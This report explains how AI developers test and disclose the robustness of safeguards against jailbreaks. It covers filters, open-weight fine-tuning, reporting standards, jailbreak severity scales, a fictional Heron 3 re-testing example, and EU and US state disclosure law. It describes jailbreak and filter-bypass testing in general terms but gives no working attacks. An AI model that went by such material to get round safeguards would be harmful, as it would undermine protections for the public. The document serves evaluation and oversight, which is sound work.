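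Anthropic also carries safeguards over from one model to another. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic explains that the model is much less capable at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos 5, so its safeguards are similar to those on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Weaker safeguards may well be enough when a successful attack would do less damage, but readers can't infer from this how often attacks succeed. The system card's description of the safeguards as "similar" also leaves unclear which parts changed.

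Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests for Sonnet 5 to keep pace with new kinds of attack, and found that the model performed about as well overall on safeguards as Claude Sonnet 4.6. What this result means depends on whether Anthropic also ran the updated tests on Sonnet 4.6. If it did, the two models are about equally robust to the newer attacks. If Sonnet 4.6's score came from older, easier attacks, an equal score for Sonnet 5 would suggest that Anthropic had improved the safeguards.

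Two models can answer under the name Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic's classifiers detect certain cyber requests, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. A cyber test of Fable 5 is therefore partly a test of Opus 4.8, and the result could change if Anthropic changed the fallback model, even if Fable 5 stayed the same. A complete description of the test would identify the snapshots of both models.

### Models that anyone can download

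An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Its refusal training comes with the weights, but filters and account bans are separate systems, so someone who wants harmful help can run the model without them.

A low attack success rate for an open-weight model may therefore depend on a filter that many copies don't have. Attacks on the downloadable model that Zhang and colleagues tested succeeded 2% of the time with an image-reading filter. A card that gave only that figure would be accurate for a company that installs the same filter, but the rate would be 30 times as high for a malicious user running the model without one.

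If OpenAI published Astra's weights, which it has not done, the results of the static and multi-turn jailbreak tests in the Astra card would still apply, because OpenAI ran those tests without its production safeguards. The four outside organisations' results would apply only to people who had rebuilt OpenAI's filters. The stricter refusals that OpenAI switches on for suspicious accounts would be useless against an attacker who controls the settings.

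Even the tests without filters would cover only the original weights. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and may weaken its refusals, deliberately or not. A test in which attackers can only send messages is therefore too narrow to support a claim about how well the model resists misuse after release. The developer would also need to fine-tune the model as an attacker might and report how much training it took to remove the refusals. If the developer has not tried this, the card should list fine-tuning as untested.

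Many developers of open-weight models also offer them through their own websites, with filters and account rules in place. Their cards need separate results for the website and the downloaded model. To use invented figures, a card might report that attacks succeeded 3% of the time on the website and 40% on the downloaded model. A single figure, such as the average, would mislead both a customer of the website and a government worried about criminals running the model on their own computers.

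Test dates matter differently for open-weight models. A developer that discovers a new jailbreak can't update copies people have already downloaded, even if it updates its own website the same day. Those copies will remain vulnerable unless their owners replace them. But the model originally tested remains available, so outsiders can repeat the same attacks years later and check the developer's figure. With a closed model such as Astra, they can't do this once OpenAI withdraws the snapshot or changes the filters around it.

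## What reporting standards ask for, and what a complete statement contains

A reporting standard that specified what developers should state about each test could close many of the gaps in the Astra card. Several groups have proposed standards, all voluntary. Some deal with tests of safeguards, others with tests of a model's abilities or with the severity of a single jailbreak. Together they cover most of what a reader needs, but STREAM, which has the most detailed requirements, doesn't require a test date.

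### Five steps for testing safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a five-step process in which the developer first states what its safeguards have to achieve. In the institute's example, a usage policy that forbids malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them. Any successful attack then shows that the developer has missed the requirement, whereas a breach of the usage policy doesn't by itself show that a safeguard failed.

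No test could prove that a developer had met such a broad requirement. The institute therefore suggests that developers also name the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they make. For example, testers could try to refute the claim that "a novice with one account and a week to spare can't get a working exploit".

The developer then lists its safeguards. The institute distinguishes those that stop people from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, those that keep attackers off the system, and those that keep the other safeguards working over time. Next, the developer gathers evidence, for instance from red-teaming or static attacks, and has outsiders collect some of it or check it. Finally, it plans regular reassessments and explains in writing why the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so.

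A test in May can't show by itself that safeguards will still work in August. That claim depends on the plan for reassessment, so a card that reports only the May results leaves out part of the justification. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers.

The AI Security Institute's later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, describes how a hypothetical developer could use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model. Red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer enters that estimate, along with evidence about what the AI system could help attackers do, into a model of how many would-be attackers the effort would deter. The calculation needs both attackers' hours and their success rate, which is a good reason to report both.

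The institute notes that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, and describes testing them separately and combining the results. Suppose refusal training and a filter each stop 90% of attacks when tested alone. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If the disguises that get past the model also get past the filter, the figure could be as high as 10%. A developer that combines results therefore needs to say so, and to give the version and test dates for each safeguard.

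### STREAM on versions and bypass attempts

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. These tests measure what a model could do to help someone build a weapon, not how well its safeguards would stop that person. But McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to apply in other areas, and two criteria deal directly with versions and safeguards.

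In the summary checklist, item 3(i) is whether the report specifies "the exact model version(s) tested". The detailed criterion is less strict. To earn half a point, a report must say which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether it had all its safeguards. If the developer tested only earlier or alternative versions, a full point also requires an estimate of how their capabilities differ from those of the released model.

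The statement "We tested the launch version" would thus satisfy much of item 3(i). That is enough while there is only one launch version, but it becomes ambiguous once the developer updates the model under the same name. Estimates of the difference between versions would also be less reliable for safeguards than for capabilities, because even closely related models can differ greatly in how often they refuse jailbreaks, as OpenAI's static test showed.

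Under item 3(ii), the report must at least state which safeguards were active in each test and whether the testers tried to bypass them. For a full point, it must also describe how rigorous the attempts were, for example by giving the time spent, or explain why there were none.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that has refusal training, a filter and "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The testers used 47 jailbreak techniques, 39 ways to get past the filter and 3 ways to recover the removed knowledge. An internal red team developed these over six weeks, in 240 person-hours. Giving the hours as well as the weeks is helpful, because a reader told only "six weeks" might assume a large team, while 240 hours over six weeks is one person working full time. On one test the model refused so often that the team spent another 12 hours on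 it.

The example doesn't include the success rate of the bypass attempts, and item 3(ii) doesn't require it. Refusals in a capability test hide what the model can do, so testers bypass the safeguards to measure it more accurately. Success rates matter far more in a safeguard test. A developer could earn full marks on item 3(ii) without telling readers how well its safeguards work.

Other STREAM criteria carry over more easily and would be useful in a report on jailbreaks. STREAM requires developers to report the number of test questions, the scoring method, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty such as a confidence interval. If a program grades the answers, the developer must state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another program. The developer must also state whether it decided what the scores would mean before or after running the test.

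### Dates in STREAM

Neither STREAM's checklist nor any of its 28 detailed criteria requires the date of testing. The closest is item 6(iv), which requires developers to report how long their staff had to consider the results before release. In the example answer, all tests had finished by 23 December 2024, the team discussed the results from 1 to 15 January, and the model came out on 25 January. But the criterion also accepts a number of days, so "two weeks" would earn the full point. STREAM's template has blanks for the release date but none for the test dates.

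The omission does less harm in a capability test, where nobody is trying to make the model fail. Users still find ways to get more out of a model after its release, so item 6(iii) of STREAM asks developers to predict how performance might improve over the next three to six months. For open-weight models, they must also look 12 to 24 months ahead. A developer could make a similar forecast about its safeguards, such as how soon it expects someone to find a universal jailbreak.

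The examples also show how easily dates become ambiguous. For item 3(i), McCaslin and colleagues invented two snapshots, dated "1/11/2024" and "15/12/2024", and a public release on "1/20/2025". The second date puts the day first and the third puts the month first, so the first could mean 1 November or 11 January. The dates of a test window need the month in words, or at least one stated format.

### Other proposals for cards

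Three proposals from earlier surveys and reviews add fields that STREAM lacks or treats only briefly.

Staufer and colleagues' Audit Cards ask for the testers' expertise, access and resources. They also ask for the point at which a result stops being valid, which is closer than anything in STREAM to specifying when a developer should test again.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a Hazard-Aware System Card, which the developer updates while the system is in use. It lists flaws the developer has fixed, each with an identifier. Security researchers already number software vulnerabilities this way through the CVE system, and the proposal adds "AI Safety Hazard" IDs for failures that don't fit it. If jailbreaks had such IDs, two developers could say whether they had tested the same one without publishing instructions for it. But a list of fixed flaws can't show which attacks still work, so a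 card would need a separate entry for those.

Appel's proposed security section would make it easier to notice when a developer had left out its security tests, but the developer could still fill the section with one sentence calling the model "robust".

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four components.

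| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing better than existing models and tools offer | The attacker gets roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can run a largely automated attack with little effort |
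| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes costly computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two components measure likelihood. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and can limit the effect of the other scores. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is asking for comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on that version until then.

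The baseline for capability gain rises as other tools improve. Anthropic, which published a similar draft scale in July, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic would rate a jailbreak as severe if it had made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could. A jailbreak that made a model find the same flaw today would provide no capability gain, because every scanner already detects it.

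A jailbreak's rating can also rise without any change to the model. On Anthropic's scale, a technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it secret, and gets the full score once it is public.

A rating needs a date for both reasons, and ideally it should also name the tools the raters used as a baseline. Otherwise, readers can easily misread trends. If a developer reports five severe jailbreaks in 2026 and one in 2028, its safeguards may have improved, or free tools may have caught up with what the jailbreaks provide. Rating the 2026 jailbreaks again against the 2028 baseline would help show which happened.

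The name and version of the scale matter too. Anthropic scores capability gain up to 4 and the Forum up to 3, so a 3 is the maximum only on the Forum's scale. Anthropic's raters can also raise the final level above the calculated one, but can never lower it.

Both scales apply to jailbreaks that someone has already found. A card that lists no severe jailbreaks could come from a developer with excellent safeguards or from one that hardly looked, so a rating can supplement but not replace the account of how the developer searched.

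### The fields of a complete statement

The table combines the proposals into one list. Items marked "Inference" come from the evidence on how test results mislead readers rather than from a proposal.

| Field | What to state | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack set and exclusions | Which attacks the testers tried, in which version and number, and which kinds they left out | AI Security Institute for types of evidence; exclusions are an inference |
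| Attacker skill and budget | The attackers' expertise and access, their hours and their number of attempts | McCaslin and colleagues; Staufer and colleagues |
| Model snapshot | An identifier with a date, and whether it is the released version | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Safeguard configuration | Every active safeguard, with its version and settings | McCaslin and colleagues for the list; versions and settings are an inference |
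| Success rule | What counted as success, who judged it and when the developer set the rule | McCaslin and colleagues, adapted from capability tests |
| Results with uncertainty | Successes and attempts, a confidence interval, and refusals of harmless requests | McCaslin and colleagues, adapted; harmless requests are an inference |
| Test window | The first and last day of each test | Inference |
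| Tester | Who ran the test, and whether they work for the developer | AI Security Institute for outside testers; Staufer and colleagues for expertise |
| Known failures | Attacks that work now, and those that worked until a stated date | Sidhpurwala and colleagues for fixed flaws; open ones are an inference |
| Last re-test | Its date, and which results it repeated | Inference |
| Re-test triggers | Events that require a new test, and a latest date for one | AI Security Institute and Staufer and colleagues; the latest date is an inference |

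If publishing some of these details would help attackers, a developer can withhold them and have an independent body confirm that it has seen them.

Naming the version of the attack set would make this easier, because the name doesn't reveal how the attacks work. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, plans to build jailbreak attacks as code that others can check and regenerate. It also wants to revise its classification of attacks as new ones appear while keeping results comparable over time. These aims conflict, because adding new attacks changes the set and makes results harder to compare. A developer can run the old version to see what has changed and the new version to see how the system performs now, then report the two rates separately.

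FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0, lists attacks that an advanced model should withstand, according to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI describes the standard as deliberately modest, because meeting it doesn't make a model secure. "Passed version 1.0 on 12 August" would still be a more useful claim than "robust to known jailbreaks", because another tester could check it.

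The success rule needs exact wording. FAR.AI's press release defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain, while the technical report's threshold is at least 75%. With 72 requests, an attack that works on exactly 54 is universal only under the technical report's definition. The difference probably affects very few attacks, but a reader would need to know which definition FAR.AI used to reproduce the counts.

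A list of components may not be enough to describe the safeguard configuration. Anthropic trains Claude Fable 5's cyber filters with a "safety margin", so they block some harmless requests to make it less likely that harmful ones get through. Anthropic can widen or narrow this margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Two tests with "cyber filters on" could therefore involve very different amounts of blocking. Reporting how often the system refused harmless requests in the same test would show readers part of the margin's downside.

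These details are also easy to lose when others repeat a result. Kumari's November 2026 article says that Anthropic's constitutional classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. It doesn't name the model, the classifier version or the date. Anthropic has revised the classifiers repeatedly since its public demonstration in February 2025, so a reader can't tell whether the 4.4% figure applies to the current ones. A developer can reduce this risk by putting the version and dates in the same sentence as the number.

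### When to test again

The AI Security Institute recommends reassessing safeguards regularly because new jailbreaks appear after release. In its example, a hypothetical developer keeps its estimate of risk up to date through continuous testing or a bounty programme, which pays people to report jailbreaks. If the estimate rises too far, the developer improves its safeguards or changes how it offers the model.

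The clearest reasons to retest a security claim are a new model snapshot, a change to a filter or its settings, and a newly found jailbreak. Repeating every test each time would be impractical, particularly for a developer that adjusts its filters often. Weeks of specialist work make sense for a new model, but a small filter change may need only the static attacks and a set of harmless requests, which a program can run overnight.

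A quick re-test still has to be large enough to detect a problem. Suppose 1.5% of attack prompts succeed. A re-test with 50 randomly chosen prompts would find no successes about 47% of the time. If an update raised the rate to 2.5%, the same re-test would still find none about 28% of the time. A developer that reported "no successes after the update" from this re-test would have very little evidence that the safeguards were as good as before.

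Relying on events alone to trigger a new test is risky too, because the developer may not hear about a jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix the ones they learn about. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks and so has an interest in better channels. Some channels exist, such as the one Anthropic opened on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but criminals who find a jailbreak have good reason not to report it. Setting a deadline for the next test, such as six months after the last one, ensures that the developer tests again even if nobody has reported a jailbreak.

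### From a vague sentence to a complete statement

Suppose a developer releases a fictional model, Heron 3, on 9 June 2026. In the first draft of the model card, the developer writes, "Heron 3 is highly resistant to jailbreaks." The developer has tested this only for chemical weapons, so the complete statement covers only that area.

| Field | Heron 3, as published on 9 June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Attack set | Static set C, version 2: 50 forbidden chemistry requests, each combined with 12 published techniques (600 prompts). Adaptive attacks by specialists on the same 50 requests |
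| Exclusions | Images, languages other than English, fine-tuning, and requests split across several accounts |
| Attacker skill and budget | Static: one attempt per prompt. Adaptive: six experienced red-teamers, 40 hours each, who could see which filter had blocked an attack |
| Model snapshot | Heron 3, snapshot of 27 April 2026, identical to the released version |
| Safeguard configuration | Refusal training, input filter 5 and output filter 8, both at the settings used at launch. Account bans switched off |
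| Success rule | Two chemists agree that the answer gives correct, usable help with the forbidden task, and a third decides if they disagree. A jailbreak is universal if it works on at least 40 of the 50 requests. The developer set both rules on 30 April |
| Results | Static: 9 of 600 prompts succeeded (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0.7–2.8%). Adaptive: no universal jailbreak in 240 hours. The system refused 20 of 500 harmless chemistry questions (4%) |
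| Test window | Static attacks and harmless questions: 4–8 May 2026. Adaptive: 11–22 May 2026 |
| Tester | Static: the developer. Adaptive: an outside company paid by the developer |
| Known failures | Two of the 12 static techniques accounted for all nine successes. The specialists' best attack worked on 11 of 50 requests |
| Last re-test | None since 22 May 2026 |
| Re-test triggers | A new snapshot, any change to a filter, or a reported jailbreak that works on at least 10 of the 50 requests. Otherwise, by 22 November 2026 |

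A reader can now see that "highly resistant" was too generous. Two techniques, which produced 100 of the 600 prompts, worked 9% of the time, and the other ten never worked. An attacker who knew this would use only those two, so 9% is a better guide to the danger than 1.5%. The confidence interval treats the 600 prompts as independent, but the successes all came from two techniques, which suggests that the interval is too narrow as a guide to other published techniques.

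The table is long for a summary page, but one sentence can give the main points: "In tests from 4 to 22 May 2026, with all filters on, Heron 3 gave forbidden chemistry help in response to 9 of 600 known attack prompts, and outside specialists found no universal jailbreak in 240 hours." The full table can go in the body of the card.

### Revising the statement

On 14 July the developer replaces output filter 8 with filter 9 because students have complained about refusals. The change triggers a re-test with the same 600 prompts, and 15 succeed. Seven of those 15 had failed in May, and one prompt that succeeded in May now fails.

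If the two filters were equally good, eight changes would split at least this unevenly about 7% of the time. The new filter is probably weaker, but the evidence isn't conclusive, and the developer should state this. The developer doesn't repeat the specialists' search, so the result of that search must keep its label, filter 8, or readers will assume it describes the product they are using.

On 3 August a researcher reports a new jailbreak. The developer confirms that it works on 43 of the 50 requests, so it is universal under the rule from April. The developer has kept filter 8 and tests the jailbreak on that too. It works on 41 requests, so it would have worked since the release in June, and the specialists missed it. On 7 August the developer switches on filter 10, which blocks most uses of the jailbreak, and its staff look for variations that still work.

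| Test window (2026) | Output filter | Attacks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4–8 May | 8 | 600 static prompts | 9 successes (1.5%) |
| 11–22 May | 8 | Outside specialists, 240 hours | No universal jailbreak found |
| 15–17 July | 9 | The same 600 prompts | 15 successes (2.5%) |
| 4–5 August | 9 | The reported jailbreak | Worked on 43 of 50 requests |
| 6 August | 8 | The reported jailbreak | Worked on 41 of 50 requests |
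| 7–8 August | 10 | The reported jailbreak | Worked on 2 of 50 requests |
| 7–8 August | 10 | The same 600 prompts | 10 successes (1.7%) |
| 10–14 August | 10 | Variations on the jailbreak, by the developer's staff, 30 hours | Best variation worked on 9 of 50 requests |

The account of the May search is still accurate, and the search shows that six specialists could miss this jailbreak in 240 hours. But the developer can no longer use it to suggest that Heron 3 had no universal jailbreak at launch. If the developer had deleted filter 8, it could not have found out whether the problem began in June or with the July update.

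The variation that works on 9 requests falls just short of the developer's trigger of 10, but it still belongs under known failures because someone with more than 30 hours might improve it. The list of triggers stays the same. The deadline for the next full test should stay at 22 November, because outside specialists last attacked the system in May. The tests the developer ran in August are not enough reason to move it to February.

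The summary also has to change: "In tests from 7 to 14 August 2026, Heron 3 with output filter 10 gave forbidden chemistry help in response to 10 of 600 known attack prompts. A universal jailbreak that had worked since launch now works on 2 of 50 requests, and a variation works on 9. Outside specialists have not tested this filter."

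## What the law requires developers to disclose

Most of the details in the Heron 3 statement would be voluntary for a real developer. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the new advanced-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require a developer to tell the public which attacks it tried on its safeguards, or when. The EU's Act comes closest to requiring this, but much of the detail goes only to a regulator. The state laws require short public summaries and forbid misleading statements.

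### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing, and to reduce the systemic risks they find.

Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain. For models with systemic risk, this includes evaluation results and, where applicable, a detailed description of the measures for internal or external adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, might well expect a "detailed description" to include the attacks and the test dates, but Annex XI lists neither, and the only date it does list is the model's release date.

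Developers must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request, but they don't have to publish it. Companies that build products on the model receive separate information, which developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice (Future of Life Institute) also commit to keeping current. This information must help those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations, which could include known jailbreaks, but the minimum list in Annex XII doesn't mention adversarial testing.

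The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

### What signatories tell the AI Office

The Code of Practice describes in much more detail how a developer can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but can show its compliance in another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

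The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The more their case for release depends on this robustness, the more thoroughly they must test it. They must also consider whether anyone has already bypassed the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective.

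Signatories send the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. It covers most fields of a complete statement.

| Field | What the Model Report must contain |
| --- | --- |
| Attack set | The tests and tasks in each relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs |
| Attacker skill and budget | The access and other resources that internal and external testers had |
| Model snapshot | A description of the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ |
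| Safeguard configuration | All safety measures and their limitations |
| Success rule and results | How the developer scored the evaluations, and all results relevant to systemic risk |
| Test window | No requirement |
| Tester | Available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows |
| Re-test triggers | Foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for release would no longer hold |

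The random samples are a useful check, because a regulator who reads five attacks can often tell whether the testers made a serious attempt. The AI Office can also ask for more. The last row resembles the obsolescence criteria that Staufer and colleagues found in none of the 20 reports they examined.

Surprisingly, the Code doesn't require signatories to say when they carried out an evaluation, even though they must give the start and end dates of any serious incident, or their best estimate. They do have to say how they carried out the evaluation, and a conscientious developer would probably include the dates.

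The Code describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods, though only as an example. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. If developers reported the test window, the AI Office could notice such a difference.

### What the European public sees

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. It normally gets access by the time the model goes on the market. It can give a developer acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the developer sends an interim report.

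The public may see much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary contains high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The developer can remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it doesn't have to mark what it removed. A developer could therefore give the AI Office hundreds of pages on the attacks it tested and tell customers only that its safeguards had withstood extensive red-teaming.

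Outside researchers may fill part of this gap. The European Commission requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the developer can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings. It also normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

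### When a Model Report must change

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for release has been materially undermined. Such grounds include a serious incident, a material change in the model's capabilities, and new developments that make the original evaluations unreliable. A newly discovered universal jailbreak could well count as such a development.

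If the developer causes the problem by deliberately changing the model, it must finish the new assessment and the update before it releases the change. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them. It must give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of approving it.

Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model hasn't changed in relevant ways, if it is at least as safe as a model they have already assessed, or if they will release a more capable one within a month. The report on an unchanged model could therefore go more than six months without a scheduled update, although attackers may have found new methods since. The duty to respond to new developments would still apply, but only once the developer had grounds to think its case for release no longer held.

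Each update must have a changelog with a version number and "the date of change". That date does not show when safeguards were tested, and neither do the dates in OpenAI's log for the Astra card.

### Three state laws

The United States has no comparable federal law, but three states have passed laws that share much of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), and its provisions appear in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026.

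All three laws apply to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's rules but not the states'. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large frontier developer must publish two documents. The first is a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer applies safeguards and uses outsiders to assess how well they work. The second is a transparency report, due by the time the developer releases a new or "substantially modified" model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the developer took to follow its framework.

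The law doesn't list adversarial testing or jailbreaks among the required contents of either the framework or the transparency report. If a developer commits to red-teaming in its framework, the transparency report should cover it in some form, but a sentence or two might be enough. The only date a transparency report must contain is the model's release date. A system card that includes the required information counts as the report, so a developer can meet this duty without giving any test dates.

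| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What developers must document about safeguard tests | Adversarial testing, for the regulator | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, for the public | Same as California | Same as California, in a machine-readable format |
| List of attacks | Not explicitly required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
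| Test dates | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| When the document must change | Whenever it is out of date; the Code adds specific triggers | With a new or substantially modified model | Same as California | Same as California |
| Independent audit | Not required by the Act | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

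New York could add a requirement for test dates without passing another law. The New York State Senate's text creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The text also requires developers to describe "in detail" in their frameworks how they handle each subject, which California's law does not.

The states also require a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This may reduce the unannounced revisions that Zhu found, but the developer doesn't have to list every change, so readers may still need to compare the two versions.

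### Which jailbreaks the state laws cover

The required summaries are about "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain serious acts with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

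A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons could easily create such a risk, but a jailbreak for cyberattacks might not, because the definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal uses a jailbroken chatbot to write an exploit and then runs the attack personally, the incident probably falls outside the definition. OpenAI's ExploitBench tests of Astra measure this kind of help, so a developer might not have to include such results in its summaries.

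The definition also excludes risks from information that anyone can find in much the same form elsewhere. The developer could therefore leave out a jailbreak that produces only textbook chemistry. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition.

### Redactions and misleading statements

Under all three state laws, a developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years. The EU's Code, by contrast, does not require developers to mark removals.

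The state laws require only summaries, which necessarily omit some details. A developer that leaves the test dates out of its summary hasn't redacted them, so it probably doesn't have to explain their absence.

The ban on misleading statements may matter more. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer must also not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. For example, a model card could be misleading, even if each sentence was true, if it implied that experts had spent months attacking the released model when they had attacked an earlier version.

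SB 53 exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that amendments added this exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. Under the final wording, a claim such as "robust to jailbreaks" would be hard to challenge, because it is harder to disprove than a specific number and a developer with some favourable test results could say that it believed the claim and had reason to.

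Only the state attorney general can seek penalties for misleading statements, so a customer can't sue under these laws. The penalties also apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model is banned from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it faces no fine under any of the three laws if it makes them.

### Audits in Illinois and the White House accord

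Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

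The Illinois General Assembly gives auditors access to unredacted versions of published documents and to any other material they reasonably need. The audit covers the whole section of the law that includes the transparency report requirement and the ban on misleading statements. An auditor could therefore compare a claim in a system card with the developer's internal test records and find out which filter was active and when the test took place.

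However, the auditor doesn't have to do this for every claim or repeat any attacks. It must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. This comes close to an attestation, but readers would still need to check whether the auditor looked at the safeguard tests.

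The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Six companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, whereas a company that skipped an Illinois audit could have to pay up to $1 million the first time.

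### Consumer law

The state laws leave other legal duties in place, including those on advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its policies, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. A company also needs a reasonable basis for any factual claim before making it, and if it says that tests support the claim, it must have those tests.

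These rules could apply to a vague security claim such as "highly resistant to jailbreaks." A business choosing a chatbot could reasonably take that to mean that someone had tested the safeguards and found them strong, though the developer might defend it as mere praise. If the developer had tried only 20 old prompts, the FTC could argue that the claim had no reasonable basis.

The rules could also apply to an outdated claim. Suppose a developer advertises in September that outside experts found no universal jailbreak, even though it learned in August that one exists. The experts' result is still accurate, but the advertisement gives customers a false impression of the product. The FTC would probably find it easier to challenge a sales page than a technical appendix that few customers read.

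The closest precedent seems to be the FTC's 2024 complaint against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. The FTC alleged, among other things, that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that photos or videos could not fool the system. Like a claim about jailbreaks, this is a claim that a system resists deliberate attempts to trick it. IntelliVision settled, so no court decided whether the FTC was right. There seems to be no published case of a regulator using consumer law against a jailbreak claim in a model card or system card.

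### A weakened filter and an unchanged card

Suppose a large developer releases an invented model, Plover 2, on 1 March 2028, and the wording of these laws hasn't changed. The developer has signed the EU's Code and offers Plover 2 in the EU and all three states. In February, its staff tried 200 known jailbreaks for chemical weapons, and Plover 2's filters blocked them all. The system card says, "Plover 2's filters block known jailbreaks for chemical weapons."

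On 1 June the developer makes the output filter less sensitive because chemistry students have complained about refusals. In an internal test, 12 of the 200 jailbreaks now work, but the developer releases the change without updating the card.

| Duty | Triggered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Update the EU Model Report | Almost certainly | The developer's case for release relied on the filter, and the change was deliberate |
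| Keep the EU technical documentation current | Probably | The old description of the tests and results no longer fits the product |
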